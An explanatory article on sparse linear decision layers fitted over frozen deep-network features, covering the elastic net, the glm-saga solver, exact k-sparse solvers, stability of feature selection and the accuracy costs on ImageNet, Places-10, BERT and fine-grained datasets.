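# Sparse Linear Decision Layers over Deep Features

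## A deep network as features and a decision layer

A sparse linear decision layer replaces the last layer of a deep neural network that sorts images or texts into classes. The standard last layer takes a few hundred or a few thousand numbers from the layers before it. For each class, it multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. The sparse version sets most of these weights to exactly zero, so each class depends on a small set of numbers, ideally small enough for a person to look at all of them.

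Wong, Santurkar and Mądry proposed the idea in this form in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021). They wanted to get around the size of the decision layer, which makes it hard for a person to read. An example is ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Its 49th layer produces 2,048 grids of 7 × 7 numbers, and the network averages each grid into a single number. The last layer turns those 2,048 averages into scores for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. That takes 2,048 × 1,000 = 2,048,000 weights. Reading one weight per second without a break would take almost 24 days.

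A sparse last layer shows how the network combines its features but not how it computes them, and this limit applies to everything that follows. In ResNet-50, replacing the last layer with a sparse one leaves the other 49 layers as hard to read as before. The network performs about 3.8 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, according to He and colleagues, and the last layer accounts for about 2 million of these, or roughly one in 1,900.

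### Features, weights and class scores

A *deep feature*, or just a feature, is one number that a network computes from an input just before its final layer, usually the output of one neuron. The *decision layer* is the final linear layer, and a *class score* is what it computes for one class. In symbols,

y = Wf + b

Here f is the list of features for one input, W is a table of weights with one row per class and one column per feature, b holds one constant per class, and y is the list of class scores. For a single class k this comes to

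yₖ = Wₖ₁f₁ + Wₖ₂f₂ + … + bₖ

The network predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing exp(yₖ) by the sum of exp(y) over all classes. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between scores matter. The choice between classes j and k therefore depends on the sum of the terms (Wⱼᵢ − Wₖᵢ)fᵢ, plus the difference between the two classes' constants.

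A decision layer is *dense* if every feature has a nonzero weight for every class, and *sparse* if most weights are exactly zero. Two counts describe how sparse it is. *Features per class* is the number of nonzero weights in a class's row, averaged over classes unless stated otherwise. *Total features* is the number of features the layer uses for at least one class.

### A toy example

Suppose a network has four features and two classes, gull and crow, and that we already know what each feature responds to, although working this out is the hard part in practice. The constants are zero. The input is a photograph of a gull over the sea, with a few branches at the edge. Each cell below gives a weight, then the weight times the feature's value.

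| Feature | Value | Dense, gull | Dense, crow | Sparse, gull | Sparse, crow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White plumage | 2.0 | 0.8 → 1.60 | −0.5 → −1.00 | 0.9 → 1.80 | 0 |
| Black plumage | 0.5 | −0.6 → −0.30 | 0.9 → 0.45 | 0 | 1.0 → 0.50 |
| Open water | 1.5 | 0.5 → 0.75 | −0.4 → −0.60 | 0.4 → 0.60 | 0 |
| Branches | 1.0 | −0.3 → −0.30 | 0.6 → 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **1.75** | **−0.55** | **2.40** | **0.50** |

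Both layers predict "gull", with a probability of about 91% for the dense layer and 87% for the sparse one. A full explanation of the dense prediction includes eight products. White plumage and water add 2.60 and 1.35 points to gull's lead over crow, while black plumage and branches subtract 0.75 and 0.90, leaving gull ahead by 2.30. The explanation of the sparse prediction is shorter. White plumage and water together give gull 2.40 points, and a trace of black plumage gives crow 0.50. The sparse layer uses three features in total, an average of 1.5 per class, and no longer uses the feature for branches.

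A photo of a badly lit crow on a beach might have feature values of 0.5 for white plumage, 1.0 for black plumage, 2.5 for water and 0 for branches. The sparse layer gives gull a score of 0.45 + 1.00 = 1.45 and crow a score of 1.00, so it wrongly predicts gull. The error is easy to trace to water, which adds 1.00 to the gull score. Without it, the scores would be 0.45 and 1.00, and the layer would predict crow. The dense layer makes the same mistake (1.05 against −0.35), and with only four features it is still possible to identify water as the cause. With 2,048 features, comparing two classes means going through 4,096 products, most of them small and many of them cancelling.

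Looking only at the largest weights in a dense layer can be misleading, because the many small weights can together contribute more to a score. If every feature equals 1, ten weights of 0.5 contribute 5 points, while 2,038 weights of 0.01 contribute more than 20. In a real layer, positive and negative terms partly cancel, but the remainder is not necessarily negligible. A weight of exactly zero can be safely ignored because it contributes nothing on any input.

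### The 2021 proposal

Wong and colleagues keep the part of the trained network that computes its features and replace the dense decision layer with a sparse one. They fit the sparse layer with the elastic net, a penalty on the size of the weights that drives most of them to zero. This produces a series of layers, from empty to nearly dense, and the user picks one that is sparse enough to read and still close to the original in accuracy. To inspect a class, the user takes the few features with nonzero weights, finds out with existing tools what each one responds to, and uses its weight to see how much it counts.

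For ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class are reportedly enough. That leaves about 20,000 to 30,000 nonzero weights instead of two million. This is still far too many to read in full, but a question about one class involves only the 20 to 30 weights in that class's row.

Their stated aim was to build debugging tools that help designers find unexpected behaviour with less manual work, rather than to characterise completely how a network decides. The examples that worried them were skin-lesion detectors that relied on irrelevant visual artefacts and comment filters that treated the mention of an identity group as a sign of toxicity. Experts had found most such faults through long studies of one system at a time. A debugging tool doesn't have to explain as much as a theory of the network. It is useful if it leads someone to a real fault, even if it misses others, and that seems the fair standard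 for judging the proposal.

### What kind of explanation this is

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls an explanation *local* if it covers one prediction and *global* if it covers the model's behaviour in general. A decision layer provides both from the same numbers. The row of weights for a class is a global explanation because it holds for every input, and the products of weights and feature values for one image are a local explanation. In the toy example, the global explanation of "gull" is just two weights, 0.9 for white plumage and 0.4 for water. From the weight on water, a reader can foresee that the layer might mistake a crow on a beach for a gull.

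Explanations also differ in whether they come from a separate method or from the model itself. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a trained model's behaviour that a separate method produces without changing the model. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, alters an input in many small ways, records how the output changes, and fits a small linear model to the results. A model has *built-in interpretability* when its own structure makes its behaviour understandable. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives linear models and decision trees as the usual examples. But being linear helps only when the model has few terms. A dense decision layer is also linear, yet its two million weights are too many for a person to make sense of.

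The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical test. Interpretability is built in if the interpretable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. A sparse decision layer passes this test. For example, setting gull's weight for water to zero changes the model's answer for the crow on the beach from gull back to crow. The explanation matches what the model does because the listed terms are the whole sum.

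The features themselves come with no such account. Wong and colleagues describe them with post-hoc tools. They apply LIME to single features and use feature visualization to search for synthetic inputs that give a feature a high value. Only the last step of the method therefore has built-in interpretability, and everything underneath is explained post hoc. In the later *MonoQPM* (2026), Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues start from a model with at most five features per class and still find polysemantic features, which respond to several unrelated things. They also remark that models with built-in interpretability frequently need further post-hoc analysis. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) is more sceptical, and warns that many supposedly interpretable designs, such as attention weights, later turned out to give unfaithful explanations. For a sparse decision layer, that concern applies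 to the descriptions of the features, since the sum itself is just arithmetic.

Replacing a network's decision layer creates a new model, and the explanation is exact only for that model. This does not matter to someone who goes on to use the sparse version, but someone who wants to debug the original dense network has to check each finding there as well, since the two models can disagree.

### Frozen features and the models that supply them

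In the 2021 proposal the features are *frozen*, meaning that the network's own weights do not change while the solver fits the new layer. Each training image therefore needs to go through the network only once, and the resulting features are stored. For ImageNet and ResNet-50, this gives a table with about 1.28 million rows and 2,048 columns, and fitting the layer becomes a large regression problem on that table. Because the dense and sparse layers use identical features, any difference in accuracy or readability comes from the weights of the decision layers alone. However, the sparse layer can only choose among features that the network learned while it had a dense layer on top. Later methods retrain the features to suit a very sparse layer.

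A linear layer can do a great deal with frozen features if they are good. DINOv2 is a family of image networks that Oquab, Darcet and colleagues trained on 142 million images without labels and described in *DINOv2* (2023). With a linear classifier on top of the frozen features, their largest model labelled 86.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. Retraining the whole network for the task raised this to 88.5%, so nearly all of the work was already in the features. (Their classifier was an ordinary one. What happens to accuracy when most of the weights go is a separate matter.)

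The counterpart for text is BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). Its base version summarises a text in 768 numbers, and a classifier for K classes adds a layer of K × 768 weights. Two classes need only 1,536 weights, but 768 features per class are still too many for a person to make sense of. For each task, Devlin and colleagues adjust all of BERT's weights together with the new layer. Wong and colleagues take BERT models already trained this way and freeze them. For images, they use a standard ResNet-50 and a "robust" one. They trained the robust one on images with small distortions designed to mislead the network, because the features of robust networks tend to make more sense to people.

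### The datasets

Classifiers usually train on the version of ImageNet that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). It consists of photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each labeled with one of 1,000 object categories. Places-10 covers ten kinds of scene, including laundromats, ski slopes and volcanoes, from the 365 in Places365, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues published in *Places* (2016).

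Two further image sets require finer distinctions, between classes that share most of their parts. CUB-2011 has 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, with 312 yes-or-no attributes per image. Caltech, which hosts it, warns that some of its images also occur in ImageNet, so the accuracy of a network pretrained on ImageNet may be measured partly on images it was trained on. Stanford Cars has 16,185 photographs of cars. Krause, Deng and colleagues presented it with 197 classes in *Collecting a Large-Scale Dataset of Fine-Grained Cars*, but the version that TensorFlow distributes has 196, typically one per make, model and year.

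There are two text datasets. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews, labeled here as "positive" or "negative". The Wikipedia toxic comments dataset has labels for general toxicity and for narrower kinds, such as threats and insults. Most of the comments are harmless, so a classifier that always answered "non-toxic" would often be right more than 90% of the time. Wong and colleagues therefore test on samples in which half the comments are toxic, so that guessing scores 50%.

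## Fitting a sparse decision layer to frozen features

Wong and colleagues fit a sparse decision layer to the stored table of frozen features in three steps. They rescale the features, solve a penalized regression problem at 100 penalty strengths, and pick one of the 100 resulting layers by its accuracy on held-out examples. The statistical methods date mostly from the 2000s. Their contribution is a solver, *glm-saga*, that can handle a million examples and a thousand classes.

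### Standardizing the features

Before the fit, each feature is shifted and scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one over the training data. Otherwise, the penalty would depend on the features' scales. To move a score by the same amount, a feature with values around 100 needs a weight only a hundredth as large as the weight on a feature with values around 1, so its penalty would be much smaller.

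After standardization, a weight is the number of points a class score gains when the feature rises by one standard deviation. A weight w on the standardized feature (f − m)/s, where m is the mean and s the standard deviation, equals a weight of w/s on the raw feature plus a change in the class's constant. The user can therefore convert the layer back to raw features after fitting, and weights of zero remain zero. The conversion changes how a score is divided between the features and the constant. For example, if a photo of a gull shows less water than the average training image, the water feature lowers the gull score on the standardized scale but raises it slightly on the raw scale.

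### The elastic net

Regression, with a single target number tᵢ for each example, is the simpler case. The fit looks for the weights w and the constant b that minimize

(1/2N) Σᵢ (tᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ [α|wⱼ| + ½(1 − α)wⱼ²]

Here N is the number of examples and xᵢⱼ is the standardized value of feature j for example i. The first part is the prediction error and the second is the *elastic net* penalty. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, divides it between the absolute values and squares of the weights. With α = 1 the penalty is the *lasso*, and with α = 0 it is *ridge regression*. Zou and Hastie proposed the mixture in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (2005). The notation follows *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010), whose software package glmnet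 is the standard tool for small problems. Wong and colleagues set α to 0.99 when they time their solver, which makes the penalty nearly the lasso.

For classification, the cross-entropy loss replaces the squared error:

−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(cᵢ | xᵢ) + λ Σₖ Σⱼ [α|Wₖⱼ| + ½(1 − α)Wₖⱼ²]

The correct class of example i is cᵢ, and p is the softmax probability that the layer assigns to it. The constants are not penalized. Adding the same number to a feature's weight in every class changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. As Friedman and colleagues point out, the penalty resolves this ambiguity. The lasso penalty is smallest when the median of the feature's weights is zero. If a feature is useful for only 20 of 1,000 classes, the other 980 get a weight of zero instead of a shared offset.

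To see where the exact zeros come from, hold all the weights but one fixed in the regression case. Because the feature has a variance of one, the loss is then ½(w − z)² plus a constant, where z is the weight that the feature would get without a penalty. Starting from w = 0, a small move towards z lowers the loss at a rate of |z|. It raises the absolute-value penalty at a rate of λα, however small the move. If |z| is below λα, every move away from zero costs more than it gains, and the best weight is exactly zero. The squared penalty is flat at zero, so the first small step costs almost nothing and the weight always moves. Putting the two together gives

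w = sign(z) · max(|z| − λα, 0) / (1 + λ(1 − α))

Take z = 0.03 and λ = 0.05. The lasso returns 0, while ridge regression returns 0.03/1.05, or about 0.029, and keeps the feature.

What the squared term adds shows up when features overlap. Suppose two features are exact copies of each other and together deserve a weight of 1. The absolute values add up to 1 whether the split is 1 and 0 or 0.5 and 0.5, so the lasso has no unique solution. The squares add up to 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the elastic net gives each copy 0.5. Zou and Hastie call this the *grouping effect*. They also prove a bound for features that are merely similar. In the notation used here, two weights of the same sign can differ by at most

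√(2(1 − ρ)) · r / (λ(1 − α))

where ρ is the correlation between the features and r is the typical size (root mean square) of the remaining errors.

With α = 0.99 the bound is very weak. For λ = 0.05 and a correlation of 0.99, it allows the weights to differ by up to 283r. Wong and colleagues list the grouping effect among the advantages of the elastic net and expect highly correlated features to enter the model together. At their setting, the bound guarantees this only for near-perfect duplicates. Friedman and colleagues make a more modest claim, that the elastic net with α just below 1 behaves much like the lasso but without its wild behaviour under extreme correlations.

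### The regularization path

Nobody knows in advance which λ gives a readable layer, so the solver works through a decreasing series of values. The layers that it produces form the *regularization path*. The path starts at the smallest λ for which every weight is still zero, which follows from the condition |z| ≤ λα:

λₘₐₓ = maxⱼ |Σᵢ xᵢⱼtᵢ| / (Nα)

In classification, tᵢ is 1 for examples of the given class and 0 for the rest, and the maximum is taken over classes as well as features. With 1,000 equally common classes, the sum divided by N is the feature's average value within the class, divided by 1,000. If the most distinctive feature in ImageNet averaged 5 standard deviations above its mean in some class, λₘₐₓ would be 0.005/0.99, or about 0.00505, and that feature would be the first to enter the model.

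Wong and colleagues follow Friedman and colleagues in using 100 values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from λₘₐₓ down to 0.001 λₘₐₓ. Each value is about 6.7% lower than the one before. The solver begins each fit from the previous solution, called a *warm start*. This saves a lot of computation because neighbouring solutions differ little. Friedman and colleagues report cases in which computing the whole path down to a small λ took less time than a single fit at that λ.

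As λ falls, more features enter a class's row, and Wong and colleagues suggest reading the order of entry as a rough ranking of usefulness. In the ImageNet and Places-10 classes they illustrate, the early features look more closely related to the object than the late ones, but this is an impression from pictures of a few classes. The order is also risky as a ranking because it reflects what a feature adds to those already in the model.

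Suppose features A and B have a correlation of 0.99 and feature C is independent of both. Fitted separately without a penalty, A would get a weight of 0.500, B 0.496 and C 0.150. Under the lasso, A enters when the threshold λα falls to 0.500. B enters only at 0.100, after C, because A already provides nearly all of B's information, even though B alone would predict almost as well as A.

### Choosing one layer

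Wong and colleagues hold out 10% of the training data to choose a layer from the path. They take the sparsest layer whose accuracy on the held-out examples is at most 5% below the best layer's, and describe the 5% as an illustration that users can change.

Statisticians tend to allow a smaller loss of accuracy. *Subgrouping by gene expression profiles to improve relapse risk prediction*, a study of childhood leukaemia, describes the two usual choices of λ with glmnet. One is the λ with the lowest cross-validation error. The other is a larger λ, with fewer features, whose error is within one standard error of that minimum. For an accuracy of about 72% on 128,000 held-out ImageNet images, one standard error is about 0.13 percentage points, so a margin of 5 points is roughly forty times as wide. The layer that Wong and colleagues pick can therefore be measurably less accurate than the best one,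 in exchange for using fewer features.

In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) limit the number of features per class before considering accuracy. For their glm-saga baseline, they choose the densest layer on the regularization path that averages at most five features per class, regardless of its accuracy.

### How glm-saga works

The glmnet package uses coordinate descent, which optimizes one weight at a time and cycles through the weights until they stop changing. Each update depends on the previous one, so the method gains little from a graphics processor (GPU), which is fast because it performs thousands of similar operations at once. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, suits GPUs better because it handles examples in batches. But a batch gives only a noisy estimate of the slope of the loss, and the noise keeps pushing weights away from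 zero unless the step size slowly shrinks to zero.

Defazio, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2014), in *SAGA*, found a way to remove most of the noise by storing the last slope computed for each example. Their method handles one example at a time. In glm-saga, Wong and colleagues apply it to batches and add the elastic net. One step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples. For each example i and class k, compute the error aᵢₖ, which is the predicted probability minus 1 if k is the correct class and minus 0 otherwise. The slope of the loss for the weight Wₖⱼ is aᵢₖxᵢⱼ. Average it over the batch and call the result g.
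2. Look up the errors stored the last time these same examples came up, and compute the old slope g′ from them. The solver also keeps ḡ, the average of the stored slopes over all training examples.
3. Change the weights by −γ(g − g′ + ḡ), where γ is the step size. Update the constants in the same way.
4. Apply the proximal step, which shrinks every weight and cuts the small ones to zero.
5. Store the new errors, and add g − g′ to ḡ after multiplying it by the batch's share of the training set.

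The correction in step 3 makes the slope used at each step vary less from example to example. For instance, suppose four examples have current slopes of 1.0, −0.8, 0.5 and −0.3, with a true average of 0.10, and stored slopes of 0.9, −0.8, 0.4 and −0.3, with an average of 0.05. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent with one example per step would use one of the current slopes, which range from −0.8 to 1.0. With the correction, the first example gives 1.0 − 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.15, and the other three give 0.05, 0.15 and 0.05. The average is still 0.10, but the values now range only from 0.05 to 0.15. The method can therefore keep a fixed step size, and weights can settle at zero.

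The proximal step takes a weight v and returns the number u that minimizes the penalty on u plus (u − v)²/2γ. With λ₁ = γλα and λ₂ = γλ(1 − α), the solution is:

- (v − λ₁)/(1 + λ₂) if v > λ₁
- (v + λ₁)/(1 + λ₂) if v < −λ₁
- 0 otherwise

With λ₁ = 0.05 and λ₂ = 0.01, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.25/1.01, or about 0.248. A weight of −0.12 becomes −0.07/1.01, or about −0.069, and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0. In the paper by Wong and colleagues, the condition for the second case is missing its minus sign and reads v < λ₁. As printed, it would turn 0.04 into 0.09/1.01, or about 0.089, enlarging a weight that should become 0. Friedman and colleagues print the correct form. Real runs use far smaller thresholds but apply them at every step.

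### One stored number per example and class

Storing every example's slope in full would be hopeless for ImageNet. With 1,281,167 images, 1,000 classes, 2,048 features and 4 bytes per number, it would take about 10.5 terabytes. But each slope is an error multiplied by a feature value, and the feature values are already in a table. Only the errors need storing, one per example and class. That makes 1.28 billion numbers, or about 5.1 gigabytes, and slightly less after the 10% hold-out. Wong and colleagues report that this fits easily in GPU memory. (Defazio and colleagues note that one number fewer per example is enough. An example's errors add up to zero across the classes, so the last one follows from the others.)

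The trick weakens the convergence guarantee, though. The slope of the squared penalty is λ(1 − α)w, which is not a multiple of an example's features and so does not fit the one-number scheme. Wong and colleagues therefore move the squared penalty into the proximal step. The gradient step then handles only the cross-entropy loss, which is not guaranteed to be *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as some parabola. Wong and colleagues rely on an analysis of batched SAGA by Gazagnadou, Gower and Salmon that requires this property. They acknowledge that its convergence guarantee no longer strictly applies, but say that the solver still converges quickly in practice.

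The gap looks more like a missing guarantee of speed than a sign that the solver might fail. Defazio and colleagues prove that the one-example version also converges on problems that are convex but not strongly convex, though the error bound then falls in proportion to one over the number of steps instead of by a constant factor at each step. *Fast Incremental Method for Nonconvex Optimization* (Reddi, Sra and colleagues, 2016) analyses regularized and batched variants on harder, nonconvex problems.

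When the solver stops matters because a fit that ends too early can leave the wrong weights at zero. In most cases, Wong and colleagues stop once a step changes the weights and constants together by a Euclidean distance of no more than 0.0001. They find that the number of nonzero weights has stopped changing by then. On ImageNet, where progress varies more from batch to batch, they stop when the training loss has not improved by more than 0.0001 for over five passes through the data.

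### Running time

Wong and colleagues timed both solvers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, using 2,048 features from a ResNet-50. Each run fitted the layer at 100 penalty values along a path. The table shows the times in minutes.

| Training examples | glmnet | glm-saga |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 13 |
| 3,000 | 25 | 17 |
| 4,000 | 39 | 19 |
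| 5,000 | 58 | 22 |
| 50,000 | 776 | 33 |

On the full set, glm-saga was more than 23 times as fast, but glmnet ran on a six-core processor and glm-saga on a graphics card, so some of the difference must come from the hardware. The growth in running time is better evidence. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 examples multiplied glmnet's time by 13 and glm-saga's by 1.5. Even this comparison slightly favors glm-saga, because the card was only 10 to 20% busy in these tests.

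Computing the full ImageNet path took about six hours. Wong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an ordinary deep-learning optimizer needed about four hours for a single penalty value on CIFAR-10. At that speed, a path of 100 values would take more than two weeks.

### Pruning and stepwise selection

Deleting the smallest weights of a dense layer is a simpler way to get a sparse one, but it can remove important features because the dense weights were fitted together. Friedman and colleagues note that ridge regression gives each of k identical features 1/k of the weight that one of them would get alone. Suppose five near-copies of a very useful feature share a weight of 1.0, so that each has 0.2, and an unrelated feature has 0.3. Deleting every weight below 0.25 removes all five copies, which together carry the strongest signal in the layer, and keeps the weaker unrelated feature.

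When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten largest weights per class in the dense ImageNet layer, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 58.5%. The same cut did not reduce accuracy on Places-10. They did not refit the remaining weights, and a pruning method that did would probably lose less accuracy.

Another option is to add features one at a time. The elastic net penalizes each weight separately, so it limits the number of features per class but not the total across classes. A layer with 20 features for each of 1,000 classes has 20,000 nonzero weights and can easily use almost all of the 2,048 features. Finding out what every feature responds to then takes as much work as before.

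Norrenbrock and colleagues deal with this in *Take 5* by first choosing a small common set of features, typically 50. They use a version of glm-saga that penalizes all of a feature's weights as one group. They run it until one new feature enters, add that feature to the set, and start again. Ordinary glm-saga then fits a sparse layer to the chosen features. The search is greedy, so it never drops an early choice that later additions have made redundant. The same researchers later used quadratic programming to choose the features jointly.

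### Exact limits on the number of weights

The most direct approach is to put a hard limit k on the number of nonzero weights and minimize the loss plus a small squared penalty, with each weight no larger than some bound M. Statisticians long avoided this problem because it is NP-hard. There are about 3.5 × 10²⁶ ways to choose 10 features out of 2,048.

Solvers avoid trying every subset of features by using *branch and bound*. They pick a feature and split the problem into two branches, one where the feature can have a nonzero weight and one where its weight must be zero. For each branch, they solve a relaxed problem in which features can be partly included, which gives a lower bound on the loss of any solution in that branch. If the bound is no lower than the loss of the best complete solution so far, they discard the branch. When no branches remain, the best solution found is provably optimal.

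Finding a provably optimal sparse layer has become much faster in the past two years. Liu, Shafiee and Lodi (2025), in *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs*, sped up the calculation of the bounds used to prove optimality. Liu, Lodi and Shafiee (2026), in *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs*, extended the work to every branch of the search and moved the heaviest calculations to a GPU. On an artificial two-class problem with 16,000 features, 16,000 examples and a limit of ten weights, their method reached a proven optimum in 88 seconds. The commercial solver Gurobi had not finished after two hours, and another, MOSEK, ran out of memory.

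Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, then processed many branches at once. This cut the time from 7,790 seconds to 101 on a problem of the same size with more strongly correlated features. A smaller problem, with 500 features and 500 examples, still took their solver 4,348 seconds and 3.76 million branches, perhaps because so few examples leave many feature sets almost tied.

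Both 2026 papers test their solvers on linear regression and two-class problems. A sentiment classifier on BERT's 768 features is about the right size for these solvers. ImageNet has 80 times as many examples as their largest synthetic problem and needs 1,000 classes in one softmax. Fitting each class separately against all the others would take 1,000 searches and produce a different model from the one glm-saga fits. The elastic net remains the practical choice for large image classifiers.

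### When the selection changes with the data

Zou and Hastie warn that when several features are highly correlated, the lasso tends to keep one of them, and the choice is more or less arbitrary. Features A and B from the earlier example show that a small change in the data can reverse this choice. With a threshold of 0.30, the lasso gives A a weight of 0.20 and B a weight of zero. If a new sample of images swaps their unpenalized weights, so that A has 0.496 and B has 0.500, the lasso gives B 0.20 and A zero. In a sample of 1,000 examples, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the two unpenalized weights by about 0.0045, so such a swap is quite likely if the features are equally good.

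Setting α to 0.99 does not help here, because B still gets zero weight. With α = 0.5 and the same threshold, A and B get weights of about 0.093 and 0.080, and the swap only exchanges these weights. The choice of features becomes stable, but the list gets longer, which defeats part of the purpose of a sparse layer.

Feature selection can also be unstable with an exact solver. Zou and Hastie call best-subset selection, which sets a hard limit on the number of features, extremely variable because each feature is either included or excluded, and a small change in the data can reverse that. An exact solver can show which other feature sets fit nearly as well. Liu and Lodi adapt theirs to collect the *Rashomon set*, here meaning every set of at most k features whose loss is within a chosen percentage of the optimum. A feature that appears in all of these sets is hard to replace, while one that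 appears in half of them probably has a substitute. For a layer fitted with glm-saga, a check that takes less compute is to refit it on several random halves of the training images and count how often each feature is selected.

How much this matters depends on the claim. Even if the choice of features was arbitrary, it is true that the layer scores gulls by white plumage and water, because those are the weights in the layer. But it doesn't follow that the network needs water to recognise gulls, since another feature might have worked equally well.

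### The penalty shrinks the weights it keeps

The lasso penalty removes weak features, but it also shrinks the weights of the features it keeps. Suppose two uncorrelated features would have weights of 0.50 and 0.35 without a penalty. A threshold of 0.30 reduces these to 0.20 and 0.05, so the ratio between them grows from about 1.4 to 4. A reader who judges importance by comparing weights will therefore underrate the features that barely passed the threshold. Smaller weights also pull the class scores closer together, so the layer tends to give less confident probabilities than its features justify.

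Zou and Hastie noticed that the elastic net shrinks weights twice, once for each term of the penalty, and they multiply the result by a constant to undo the shrinkage from the squared term. Friedman and colleagues leave this correction out, and so do Wong and colleagues. With α = 0.99 the correction would hardly matter, because almost all the shrinkage comes from the absolute-value term. A more effective remedy is to use the penalty only to choose features, then refit their weights without the absolute-value term. Liu and Lodi's solver does this for every candidate set it considers. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock and colleagues keep the sparse weights fixed and retrain the rest of the network to suit them.

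## What sparsity costs in accuracy

On ImageNet, a decision layer with 20 to 30 features per class is about two percentage points less accurate than the dense layer it replaces. With five features per class, the loss grows to about 18 points if the features stay frozen. The loss therefore depends mostly on the number of features allowed per class, but it also varies with the network that supplies the features.

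### Accuracies in the 2021 study

Wong and colleagues compare each network's original dense layer with one sparse layer from the regularization path. The table shows test accuracy in percent for some of their tasks. Toxic-BERT and Debiased-BERT are BERT models that detect toxic comments. Debiased-BERT's developers tried to stop it from treating mentions of identity groups as a sign of toxicity.

| Task and network | Dense | Sparse | Change |
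|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 74.03 | 72.24 | −1.79 |
| ImageNet, wider ResNet | 77.07 | 73.48 | −3.59 |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 | 61.23 | 59.99 | −1.24 |
| Places-10, ResNet-50 | 83.30 | 77.40 | −5.90 |
| Places-10, robust ResNet-50 | 80.20 | 77.80 | −2.40 |
| SST, BERT | 91.51 | 90.37 | −1.14 |
| Toxic comments, Toxic-BERT | 83.33 | 82.47 | −0.86 |
| Insults, Toxic-BERT | 72.72 | 77.14 | +4.42 |
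| Toxic comments, Debiased-BERT | 91.61 | 87.59 | −4.02 |
| Threats, Debiased-BERT | 77.49 | 68.96 | −8.53 |

(For SST, the paper's appendix gives the sparse layer 90.71% instead of 90.37%.)

The loss of 1.79 points on ImageNet means about 900 more mistakes on 50,000 test images. On Places-10, the standard network's error rate rises from 16.7% to 22.6%, so the sparse layer makes about a third more mistakes. The wider ResNet loses more accuracy than the standard one, which shrinks its lead from 3.0 points to 1.2.

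Wong and colleagues tested both toxicity models on six labels each, and sparsity lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 cases. The average loss was 1.5 points for Toxic-BERT and 5.7 for Debiased-BERT. These losses are larger than they look because guessing already scores 50% on the balanced test comments. For severe toxicity, Debiased-BERT drops from 63.1% to 55.9%, losing more than half of its advantage over guessing.

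Only the results for the insult label support Wong and colleagues' remark that toxicity classifiers generalize better with a sparse layer. Even there, sparsity may not be the cause, because the dense layer came with the downloaded model, while Wong and colleagues fitted the sparse layer afresh by a different procedure. Fitting a new dense layer by the same procedure would show how much of the gain comes from sparsity.

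### The selection rule sets the size of the loss

Wong and colleagues choose the sparsest layer whose held-out accuracy is within 5% of the best, so they give up accuracy for sparsity up to that limit. A 1% limit would produce smaller losses in the table and longer lists of features. The main finding is therefore how few features remain at the 5% limit.

The losses on test data still differ substantially from 5 points, for several possible reasons. The rule compares a layer with the best one on the path, not with the original dense layer. The held-out examples come from the training data, so the network had probably already seen them, and accuracy on them is an imperfect predictor of accuracy on new examples. If the held-out comments were not balanced like the test comments, a layer could also miss many threats and still stay within the 5%.

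The whole curve of accuracy against sparsity is more informative than any single layer on it. Wong and colleagues could make decision layers up to 100 times sparser with little loss of accuracy. An accurate ImageNet layer can use about 20 features per class, or 1% of the dense layer's 2,048. The toxicity classifiers need fewer than ten of BERT's 768 features.

The robust ResNet-50 seems to need more features per class than the standard network. For an experiment with human participants, Wong and colleagues used a sparse layer on the robust network with 39 features per class. Its accuracy was 57.65%, 3.6 points below the dense layer's. The standard network lost less accuracy with fewer features. The robust network's features may be easier to understand, but a reader may have to look at more of them.

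### Five features per class

Twenty features are still a lot to keep in mind at once. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) aims for five, citing psychological findings that people can handle about seven items at a time. Its method retrains the network, but the paper includes a baseline that uses glm-saga to fit layers to the frozen features of a ResNet-50. The table shows the paper's results, averaged over several runs.

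| Dataset | Dense accuracy | Accuracy with five features per class | Total features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 58.0% | 1,627 |
| CUB | 86.6% | 78.0% | 809 |
| Stanford Cars | 92.1% | 86.8% | 807 |

Accuracy drops by 18.1 points on ImageNet, 8.6 on CUB and 5.3 on Stanford Cars. The ImageNet network differs from the one in the 2021 study, so the two dense accuracies also differ. But the drops in the two studies are so far apart that the general shape of the curve is clear. Accuracy is nearly flat down to a few dozen features per class and falls steeply somewhere between 20 and five.

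### Features per class and total features

The last column of the table shows that a layer with few features per class can still use many features in total, and understanding the whole layer requires interpreting all of them. The ImageNet layer uses an average of five features per class but draws on 79% of the network's features.

On CUB, 200 classes with five features each give 1,000 nonzero weights, spread over 809 features, so at least 618 of these features have a nonzero weight for only one class. The layer therefore shows little about what different birds have in common, and understanding all of it means interpreting all 809 features, about four per class.

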